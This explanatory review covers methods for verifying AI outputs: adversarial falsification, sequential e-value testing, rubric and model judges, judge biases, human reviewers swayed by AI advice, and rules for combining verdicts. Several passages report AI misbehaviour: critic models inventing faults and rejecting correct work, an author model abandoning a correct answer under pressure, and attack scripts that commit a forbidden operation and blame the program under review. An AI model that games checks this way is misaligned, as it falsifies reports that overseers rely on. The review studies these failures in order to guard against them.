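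The first was a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents endorsed it, including some told to refute it, and ten dedicated reviewers confirmed it unanimously. An agent with a fresh context then compiled the library and ran three test cases. A real flaw would have made the program respond differently to two kinds of bad input, but the responses were identical. All the other agents had reasoned from the same false assumption about the code. Agarwal thinks they relied on reasoning partly out of habit from reviewing the C++ standard, where there is no program to run. The failure led Agarwal to make the Stage C test compulsory.

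The second was a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. The agents unanimously rejected it because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that nobody could plausibly deliver. They had failed to find a smaller trigger, but had not shown that one was impossible. The flaw was reinstated only because Agarwal overrode the rejection and an agent assigned to search for other triggers found one of 4.8 kilobytes. It now has a CVE identifier.

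Agarwal, who has expertise in the field, ran the campaign alone, and nobody has repeated it. No experiment removed a stage to see what it contributed, so we can't tell from the results whether hiding the advocate's argument or using a second model family helped. Nobody has measured recall, the share of real defects that pass review. The compulsory test has the strongest support, because one test settled a question that dozens of agents had got wrong.

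### Controlling false acceptances over a series of tests

A system that can keep running tests until one comes out in its favour will eventually accept a false claim by luck. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that limits this risk. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses.

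Suppose the claim is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is that there is no such relationship. One model picks something that should be true if the null is true, for instance that ZAP70's activity doesn't correlate with the activity of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. Another model tests this on data and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null is true. POPPER accepts the original claim once it has enough evidence against the null. Otherwise the claim remains unconfirmed, but POPPER hasn't refuted it.

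Accepting the claim at the first p-value below 0.1 would be too lenient, because five independent tests of a false claim have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of producing at least one p-value that low.

POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value. An e-value is a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 when the null is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. The conversion is

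*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues' published figures match κ = 1/2, which gives *e* = 1/(2√*p*). If the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√*p*) over that range is 1.

POPPER multiplies the e-values as they arrive. If each one is valid given everything that came before, the product also averages at most 1 under the null. Because the product is never negative, it then reaches 10 at most a tenth of the time. So POPPER accepts the claim when the product reaches 10 if users will tolerate a false acceptance rate of 10%, or 1/α for a rate of α. This limit on false acceptances holds even though POPPER decides after each test whether to run another.

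Here is the calculation for the ZAP70 claim, using the p-values that Huang and colleagues report.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions with proteins in the pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity | No result | – | 2.67 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

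The first test found nothing and halved the product, so uninformative tests make a claim harder to accept. The fourth test raised the product above 10, and POPPER accepted the claim. Huang and colleagues give the final product as 30.8, apparently because they counted the test without a result as 0.5, but this doesn't change the decision.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. Every tested statement must follow from the null hypothesis. POPPER must choose each test without access to that test's data, so the model that designs the tests receives only descriptions of the datasets. The decision to stop must depend only on evidence already gathered.

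The first condition is the weakest because it depends on a model's judgement. POPPER has a model screen out irrelevant tests, since refuting an irrelevant statement is no evidence for or against the claim. Without this screening, the false acceptance rate on interleukin-2 claims rose from 8% to 34%. When Claude Haiku 3.5 ran the system instead of the stronger Claude Sonnet 3.5, the rate reached 78%. The mathematics is the same in each case, but it can't correct for an irrelevant test or a p-value the model misread. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure in Huang and colleagues' analysis, at 36%.

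With Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a target false acceptance rate of 10%, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false claims and 58% to 64% of the true ones across three sets of claims. Nine computational biologists had similar error rates on a small sample but took almost ten times as long.

The precision of any check also depends on the base rate of true claims. If 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and POPPER accepts 60% of those and 10% of the false ones, it accepts 60 true claims and 90 false ones, so its precision is 40%.

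### A fresh session and a second round

Agarwal hid the advocates' reasoning from some attackers, believing it would influence them. Tae-Eun Song tested a related idea in two studies from March 2026 and later revised the first. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed each piece three times in each of four ways, for 360 reviews in total.

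| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session that wrote the piece | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review in that session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session, with only the piece | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 combines the first two columns into a score that is high only when both are high. Song originally reported that a new session given only the piece beat all three alternatives. Song later checked the records and found that in one run of the same-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. After Song excluded that run, the new session's lead over a single same-session review was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.26).

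Fresh-session reviews did score significantly higher than second reviews in the same session (*p* = 0.004), although the fresh reviews were in English and the repeated ones in Korean, which may have affected the scores. The evidence therefore favours doing a second review in a fresh session, but it doesn't show that a fresh review beats a single self-review. All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors, at least according to the software that matched findings to errors, so a review that finds no errors would be weak evidence that the output is correct.

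Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether further rounds of review would catch more errors. The reviewer asked questions about the piece, a new session answered as its author, and another session read the exchange and reviewed the piece again. Compared with a single fresh review, this raised the number of planted errors found per piece slightly, from 2.64 to 3.03, but false findings rose by 62%, from 5.23 to 8.47. F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. The single review scores higher here than in the first study because Song improved the matching software. Adding a second fresh review without the exchange gave an even lower F1 of 0.263.

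Song argues that reviewers are under pressure to report something new after the obvious errors are gone. In one case, a second round produced seven new findings, one of which was genuine. Some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the piece.

The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because it penalises a reviewer for reporting the same error twice. Without the repeats, the share of correct findings falls from about 34% to 26%, rather than from 30% to 20% as in Song's figures. Whether a second round is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check an objection, since each additional true error came with about eight additional mistaken objections. A computer can run eight suspect inputs in seconds, but a person who has to read eight mistaken objections for each good one may stop reading them.

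### Solvers paired with falsifiers

A long written proof often contains nothing that can be run as a test. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system for such problems that pairs each candidate argument with a falsifier. The system starts most stages with 16 candidates. The falsifier looks for counterexamples, invalid steps, circular reasoning, misused theorems, and differences between what the argument proves and what it was supposed to prove. It rates each section as ready, conditional or rejected, but may not repair it.

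Each objection stays attached to its candidate. Another model then combines up to five candidates into a new one, considering their objections. In the strategy stage, for each serious objection, this model must drop, weaken or repair the disputed claim, give a specific mathematical reason why the objection is wrong, or pass the objection on as unresolved. Without this rule, a polished new draft could hide a gap that a falsifier had already found.

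One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the finished proof, no matter how many reviewers approve it. The falsifiers may call a strategy falsified only if they have a valid argument or a reproducible test. A program that crashes during a check counts as missing evidence.

On a benchmark of 300 research-level theorems, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% by itself and 54.0% inside this system, according to an automatic grader. The system uses far more computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the falsifiers contributed. To isolate the effect of running code, a second experiment used 222 programming problems. The system solved 213 by reasoning alone and 218 when it could also compile and run its programs.

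### When the attacker invents a fault

A reviewer told to find a fault may report one that isn't there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be faulty, and that more detailed prompts can make this worse. In one exchange from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the reviewer rejected a correct answer of 17, arguing from a real theorem about triangles that the number had to be smaller. The model that wrote the answer then changed it to 7.

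Some invented faults come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used models from other families to review Claude's work and sorted their 1,995 false findings by keyword. In 136, the review wrongly listed a feature or tool associated with Claude as non-existent.

Making a reviewer more suspicious can also lead it to reject more correct work. Deng and colleagues compared two training runs, one of which penalised the model for accepting faulty programs. On hard problems, the penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the model rejected rose from 23% to 37%.

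Reviewers can also be too lenient. In every pairing of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they fabricated objections to correct ones. Telling reviewers to be less critical would make that problem worse.

A better remedy is to check each refutation before acting on it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted research in economic theory, treats every objection from the attacking model as a lead for a person to investigate. For programs, much of this checking can be automated. A valid refutation must use a legal input, run the program under review, and show that the program's response is wrong.

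The second requirement is easy to overlook. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes attack scripts that perform a forbidden operation themselves and then report it as the program's fault. The paper's system screens out such scripts before running them. Agarwal had a similar case in which a test detected its own computation and reported a leak in the library.

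Meeting the third requirement takes a specification. Entering 29 February 2100 shows that the calendar patch accepts the date, but someone must know the leap-year rule to call that an error. Deng and colleagues had reference solutions for this, but most pipelines don't.

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a critic during training. The critic names one likely error in a text or program, and an outside validator checks whether the error is real. The critic is rewarded only if it is, so it gains nothing by inventing errors. A model trained this way to write eight-sentence biographies reached 88.9% factual accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a method that checks every fact, and the training needed less than a fifth as many checks.

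Objections that consist only of argument are harder to check. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) added a critic to audit a code reviewer's objections, which at first made the reviews worse. Measured against human reviewers' comments on 100 code changes, F1 was 0.457 with the critic and 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case the critic agreed with all the reviewer's tentative concerns and added another speculative one. In another it raised a real fault, then withdrew it when the reviewer disagreed without citing any code.

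Qiu and Gill then changed the rules so that the two agents had to settle disputes by citing code, and F1 rose to 0.533, the highest score among the methods they compared. They wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

Requiring proof of every fault lets some faulty outputs through, because a reviewer can be right about a fault without being able to demonstrate it. On the 1,046 faulty programs that had passed standard tests, Deng and colleagues' trained model classified 83% as faulty but found working counterexamples for only 51%. A pipeline that rejected every program the model classified as faulty would let through 17% of these programs, and one that required a working counterexample would let through 49%. The stricter rule would protect correct programs, since they have no valid counterexamples. A pipeline can instead reject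 an output when a refutation holds up and send unproven objections to a judge.

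## Structured judgement by models and people

Unproven objections and questions that no test can settle go to a judge. A judge who is asked only "is this good?" has to decide what counts as good, how much each fault matters and how closely to look. In structured judgement, the pipeline's designers make those choices in advance. They split the question into criteria, describe the levels of the scale and require evidence for each verdict. They may also have the judge mark a long argument step by step, and they keep judges from seeing one another's scores.

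### One rubric applied to one answer

A rubric is a written set of criteria with a rule for scoring each one. Suppose the calendar's developers release the faulty leap-year patch as version 4.2 and ask a model for a notice to users. The notice should explain the crash, name the affected versions and tell users what to do. The model writes, "The calendar crashed when opened on 29 February. Install version 4.2, which fixes the crash and accepts only real dates." According to the developers' records, the crash affects versions 4.0 and 4.1, and version 4.2 accepts 29 February 2100.

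| Criterion | The notice passes if | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | It explains when the crash happens | "crashed when opened on 29 February" | Pass |
| Versions | It names 4.0 and 4.1 | Neither number appears | Fail |
| Action | It tells users what to do | "Install version 4.2" | Pass |
| Accuracy | Every claim agrees with the records | "accepts only real dates" conflicts with the 2100 test | Fail |
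| Clarity | A user who can't program can follow it | It contains no technical terms | Pass |

A judge giving one overall mark might reasonably score this notice four out of five, because it is short, clear and mostly right. The rubric shows the reviser that it needs two version numbers added and a claim deleted. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) objects to single overall scores because they hide the reasoning behind them, and because only a strong judge can weigh everything at once reliably.

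Some criteria can be judged pass or fail, while others need grades. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict on factual accuracy 87% of the time. On graded criteria, it chose exactly the right level only 38% to 58% of the time, but came within one level in 85% to 93% of cases. Such grades are good enough to follow a trend but a poor basis for a rule that accepts a 4 and rejects a 3.

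### Judges who approve too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how well models judge feedback on students' code. They collected 366 incorrect Python programs from high-school assignments and had 14 language models write feedback on each one. All 14 models then classified every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments written by six of the models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

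Most of the judges passed more than 96% of valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. This bias has little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Passing 96% of valid comments and catching 25% of invalid ones gives an accuracy of about 91%, slightly below the 92.5% from approving every comment.

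These judges' structured prompt already required them to list the student's mistakes, compare the code with a corrected version and write an analysis of each comment before classifying it. This written reasoning did not prevent the bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the highest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but also passed the lowest share of valid ones (83.8%).

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, since most judges approved most of them. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges mark it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments and passed 95.5% of valid ones. It was also robust to missing verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the total because judges often failed to follow the required format. The veto counts only explicit rejections, whereas a rule requiring ten approvals would count each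 missing verdict as a vote against.

The veto would modestly improve the precision of acceptance, from 92.5% to 94.5%. If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, it would reject about 23 of them and let 52 through, while also rejecting 42 valid comments. Lowering the threshold to a single vote would catch at most 74% of invalid comments, because all 14 judges missed the other 26%. It could also reject up to 42% of valid comments, since the judges unanimously recognised only 58% as valid.

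Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so a pipeline for another task would need its own labels. They could also use labels from five models to estimate the share of valid comments from a sixth to within 1.2 percentage points, but that correction helps only with scoring models.

### Telling the judge what to look for

A judge's instructions can determine which errors it finds. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took sound explanations of moral judgements about situations shown in pictures and planted one error in each by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then compared three prompts for a model judge.

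| Prompt | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Definitions of the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Extra instruction to check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When asked the general question, the judge passes 80% of sound explanations and 69% of those with a missing step. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that no step is missing by only about 1.2. Adding definitions raises that factor to 3.8, and the judge rejects no more sound explanations than before. The extra instruction raises the factor to 5, but the judge then rejects half of the sound explanations and misses more contradictions. Definitions are the better general choice, and the extra instruction makes sense where an omission would be very harmful.

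Repeating a vague question is a poor substitute for asking a specific one. When Park and colleagues ran the check five times per explanation, the judge found the contradictions every time but found only 42% of the omissions in any of the five runs.

Splitting an answer into claims can make omissions harder to see, because a judge can confirm every claim in an answer that leaves out half of what it should contain. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. In one dataset, half the candidates contained only half of the reference's short answers. GPT-4.1 labelled 16% of these as incomplete when it listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference, but 87% when it listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the candidate.

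Three judges were 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate on this dataset when they split the reference than when they used a rubric without splitting. But on answers that repeated popular misconceptions, splitting the candidate worked at least as well as the unsplit rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) likewise warns that splitting is not always better. A judge looking for falsehoods should list the answer's claims, and one looking for gaps should list the requirements.

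Zhang made the incomplete answers by shortening the reference answers, so the test favoured methods that judge completeness strictly. On 60 cases that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, splitting the candidate did slightly better than the unsplit rubric. Which method to choose therefore depends on how complete the user needs answers to be.

Longer instructions can also shift a judge's errors from false acceptances towards false rejections without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models on 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%. False acceptances made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one, while accuracy barely changed. For a judge that makes 21 errors, this means 17 false acceptances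 and 4 false rejections with the minimal prompt, compared with 11 and 10 with the most detailed one.

The choice of model mattered even more. On answers where most but not all judges agreed, GPT-5.5 made only false rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash made only false acceptances. The answers came from another Gemini model, which may partly explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient. The accuracy figures are probably too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated any verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge set-ups as correct and resolved only the remaining cases by hand.

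### Finer scales, repeated scores and split criteria

When a model scores an output, it assigns a probability to each possible score, but an ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. If one output has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another has a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, an ordinary judge gives both a 5. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability-weighted average instead, which gives 4.6 and 4.9. The system, developed at Stanford, Berkeley and Nvidia, then averages these scores over repeated evaluations and several criteria.

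They tested it on pairs of attempts at the same computing task, one successful and one failed, and counted how often the successful attempt got the higher score.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores included in the average, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Evaluations per attempt, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from 1 to 3 | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected format, and whether the logs showed no signs of failure. Repeated scoring reduces random variation but does not remove errors that the judge makes every time, so the gains level off.

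An ordinary judge gave tied scores in 26.7% of comparisons. On one difficult pair, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale tied in 88 of 100 runs, chose correctly in 12 and never chose wrongly. With a 20-point scale and averaging, the judge chose correctly in 77 runs and wrongly in 23. That is an improvement if the system must pick one candidate, but a pipeline that can send undecided cases to a person may do better to keep the ties, because they show that the judge can hardly tell the outputs apart.

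All these figures measure ranking, so the better of two outputs can still be wrong. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Kwok and colleagues used the scores to choose among five attempts per task. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have reached 92.1%. To accept or reject a single output, a pipeline also needs a cut-off score and the error rates at that cut-off.

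Other studies differ on the best scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that model and human ratings agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly smaller errors with scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than with 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. On the scale from −3 to 3, judges overestimated how toxic sentences were, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint. Detailed descriptions of the levels reduced this problem.

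The wording of a rubric's levels can also lead to inconsistent scoring. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models and human raters apply labels such as "entirely accurate" differently, with some judges using the top level too rarely and others too often. A description that a judge can check, such as "no claim conflicts with the source", leaves less room for these differences.

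### Marking a proof step by step

A long proof can look convincing as a whole even if one of its steps is wrong. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) has a model split a proof into steps, which all start as open, and try to mark each one as verified or flawed. The model rewrites each step in more detail, listing what the step uses from earlier in the proof and from outside theorems. It may mark the step as verified only if the detailed argument is complete and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. To mark a step as flawed, it must state the exact error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and confirm it in a second check.

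The system accepts a proof only if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five consecutive attempts bring no progress. Sun tested it on 21 research-level proofs that experts had assessed, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
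| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Full step-level method | 8 | 10 |

Plain sentence-by-sentence marking and the full method each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reading the proofs in small pieces. The stricter rules removed one false acceptance but added one false rejection. The sample is too small to establish a low false acceptance rate, because a method that accepts 26% of invalid proofs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting all ten in the sample.

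Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told simply to find flaws or significant gaps. Sun suspects that the model had learned from public discussions of these proofs, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

The three valid proofs that the full method failed to accept relied on conventions that experts leave unstated. Two of them dealt with matrices whose diagonal entries are positive in practice, although the stated definition allows zeros. A pipeline can avoid some of these false rejections by sending "open" steps to an expert instead of treating them as "flawed".

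*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheaper method to score proofs of 300 results from theoretical computer science. Its verifier calls Gemini 3.1 Flash four times and accepts a proof if at least three calls return "correct". Each call includes the published proof for comparison and instructions to check the logic, the use of variables, the exact quantities, and whether the argument has substance or just sounds technical.

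The verifier agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, but half of the proofs were incorrect, and it could have accepted up to almost 20% of those. Paparas and colleagues also appear to have tuned the prompt on the same proofs, so the verifier may be less accurate on new ones. Their method needs a published proof, so it suits a benchmark but not the checking of a new theorem. The four calls also use the same model, so they can make the same mistake.

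### Hiding earlier scores

Judges give independent verdicts only if they don't see earlier ones. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The text had not changed, and the earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about quality.

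Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number. In a closer look at GPT-4.1, adding these details had a large effect, but it made little difference how low the earlier score was.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same problem in a company's human-labelled classification data. Showing an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier result removed the effect in their scoring tests. The safest remedy is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

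The order in which two outputs are presented can also affect a judge's verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that even a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Running each comparison in both orders exposes these cases.

### People as judges

People also make errors when they judge outputs, and they often disagree about the right verdict. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, human raters' agreement scored 0.86 on the sentiment of sentences but only 0.68 on toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people applied a rubric to 90 cases between them. They matched a model judge's verdict 86.7% of the time and agreed with it about as closely as they agreed with each other.

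Agreement between a model and human raters is reassuring only if people are good at the task. Park and colleagues also showed their explanations to 800 people, one explanation each. They noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of omissions, and they reported an error in 15.5% of sound explanations. People and models both often miss omissions, so a model can agree closely with human raters and still overlook the same errors.

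People's view of the conclusion also affected how they judged the reasoning. When a sound explanation led to a verdict that contradicted the dataset's label, 27% of people reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 4% when the verdict matched. Confident wording made people less careful, lowering the share who reported an error from 47% to 40.5%.

Seeing a model's verdict first can do far more damage. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real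 system might be wrong less often, or in more obvious ways, so these figures don't apply directly to clinics.

Errors in AI advice can still mislead people trained to use AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

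*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than having no advice. So whether a reviewer should see the model's verdict depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Reviewers probably grow less careful as they tire, but controlled evidence on how much this affects their checking of AI outputs is hard to find.

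A pipeline can still benefit from the model's advice if the reviewer records a verdict before seeing it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed a similar diagnostic system, in which the clinician and the AI assess a case separately and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two. This makes disagreements visible, whereas a reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may never form a different view.

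### What people still decide

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that human review scores are a poor standard of truth. Reviewers who lack the time to verify a claim rely on easier signals, such as a small gain on a benchmark or apparent technical depth, and a model trained to predict their scores would learn to rely on the same signals. The paper recommends using AI to produce evidence that others can check. Where decisive checks exist, it treats human judgement mainly as a way to decide which work deserves attention.

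A correct output may still be insignificant, unsuited to its purpose or an answer to the wrong question. Suppose the model corrects the calendar notice so that it meets all five criteria. Users may still want to know whether they lost the appointments they had saved for 29 February, but the developers forgot to ask for that information. Someone who knows the users can spot the omission, but a judge who only applies the rubric will pass the notice. A model might spot it too if it knew enough about the users, but people still have to decide what they need the notice for.

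*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes that experts list the information an answer must contain, and that a model only check whether each item is there. The experts do this before the model gives any verdict, so they can't simply approve what it proposes. The paper also notes that people refine their standards as they work through examples. Experts may therefore need to revise their list after the first batch of outputs, and the model then has to score that batch again.

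## Rules that turn several verdicts into one decision

Once the tests, the adversarial reviewer and the judge have each returned a verdict, the pipeline needs a rule for combining them. The rule can matter as much as the checks. Suppose a pipeline adds Check B, which passes 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, to Check A, which passes 95% and 20%. If the two checks err independently, which real checks often don't, their verdicts divide the earlier batch of 600 correct and 400 wrong outputs like this:

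| Verdicts | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 513 | 24 | 95.5% |
| Only A passes | 57 | 56 | 50.4% |
| Only B passes | 27 | 96 | 22.0% |
| Neither passes | 3 | 224 | 1.3% |

### Counting passes

The strictest rule accepts an output only if it passes every check. Here it accepts 513 correct outputs and 24 wrong ones, a precision of 95.5%, compared with 87.7% for Check A alone. It also rejects 87 correct outputs, while Check A alone rejects 30. The most lenient rule accepts an output if it passes at least one check. It accepts 597 correct outputs and 176 wrong ones, a precision of 77.2%, which is lower than that of either check alone.

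For *n* independent checks with false acceptance rates *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and false rejection rates *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the combined rates are:

| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ | 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ) |
| Any may pass | 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ) | *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ |

Under the strict rule, false rejections add up quickly. Ten checks that each fail 5% of correct outputs would together reject 40% of them.

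A rule can also require at least *k* passes from *n* checks. If every check has the same false acceptance rate *a*, the combined rate is the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) *a*ʲ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* checks from *n*. With three independent checks as good as Check A, the results for the same batch are:

| Passes required | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
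|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 600 | 195 | 75.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 596 | 42 | 93.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 514 | 3 | 99.4% |

Requiring two out of three checks to agree produces fewer errors of both kinds than using Check A alone. The best *k* depends on how the checks tend to err. Jain and colleagues' judges approved almost everything, so a majority vote caught few bad comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four of the 14 judges voted against it worked better.

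Pipelines often mix these rules. BioCypher's *13 Stages in Detail* documents an open-source pipeline for evaluating models' answers. A judge model fills in a form from the free-text answer, and a program compares the form with the known answer and tests the text against set patterns. The answer must pass both checks. If the form doesn't match, a model can reverse that failure by ruling that the answer means the same thing as the known one, but a failed pattern test is final. A fallback like this helps when correct answers fail because of their notation, but it also adds its own mistakes. If a strict comparison passes no wrong answers and the fallback passes a third of them, the combination passes a third.

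### Weighing each verdict

An output that passes only A is correct half the time, and one that passes only B is correct 22% of the time, but counting passes treats the two outputs the same. A better rule weights each verdict by how much it changes the odds that the output is correct. A pass multiplies those odds by (1 − *r*)/*a*, the ratio already given for Check A, and a failure multiplies them by *r*/(1 − *a*).

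| | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | Multiplies the odds by 4.75 | Divides the odds by 16 |
| Check B | Multiplies the odds by 3 | Divides the odds by 7 |

The batch starts with odds of 600 to 400, or 1.5. Two passes raise them to 1.5 × 4.75 × 3, or about 21.4, which is the 95.5% in the first table. Programs usually add the logarithms of these factors, called log-likelihood ratios, because adding is more convenient than multiplying:

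log odds after the checks = log odds before + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Each *w* is the logarithm of the factor for the verdict the check returned. A check that crashed adds zero if crashes are equally common on correct and wrong outputs.

Unlike a count of passes, this rule takes the base rate into account. In the harder batch, with 200 correct outputs and 800 wrong ones, the odds that an output is correct start at 0.25, and two passes raise them only to 3.6. An output that passes both checks is therefore correct 78% of the time.

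### Learning the weights without an answer key

Calculating the weights requires error rates, which are normally measured on many outputs already known to be right or wrong. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates from how often they agreed about the same patients, even though nobody knew the right assessments.

A small example shows how this is possible. Write *d* for the difference between a check's pass rate on correct outputs and its pass rate on wrong ones, so *d* is 0.75 for Check A and 0.60 for Check B. If two checks err independently, then

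share that both pass − (share A passes × share B passes) = *b*(1 − *b*) × *d*(A) × *d*(B)

where *b* is the base rate. Anyone can measure the left side without knowing which outputs are correct. Here it is 0.537 − 0.65 × 0.66, or 0.108. Now add a third check, C, that passes 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. The same calculation gives 0.072 for A and C, and 0.0576 for B and C. That makes three equations with three unknowns. If the base rate is known to be 0.6, then *d*(A)² = (0.108 × 0.072) / (0.0576 × 0.24) = 0.5625, so *d*(A) is 0.75. Check A passes 65% of all outputs, so it must pass 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

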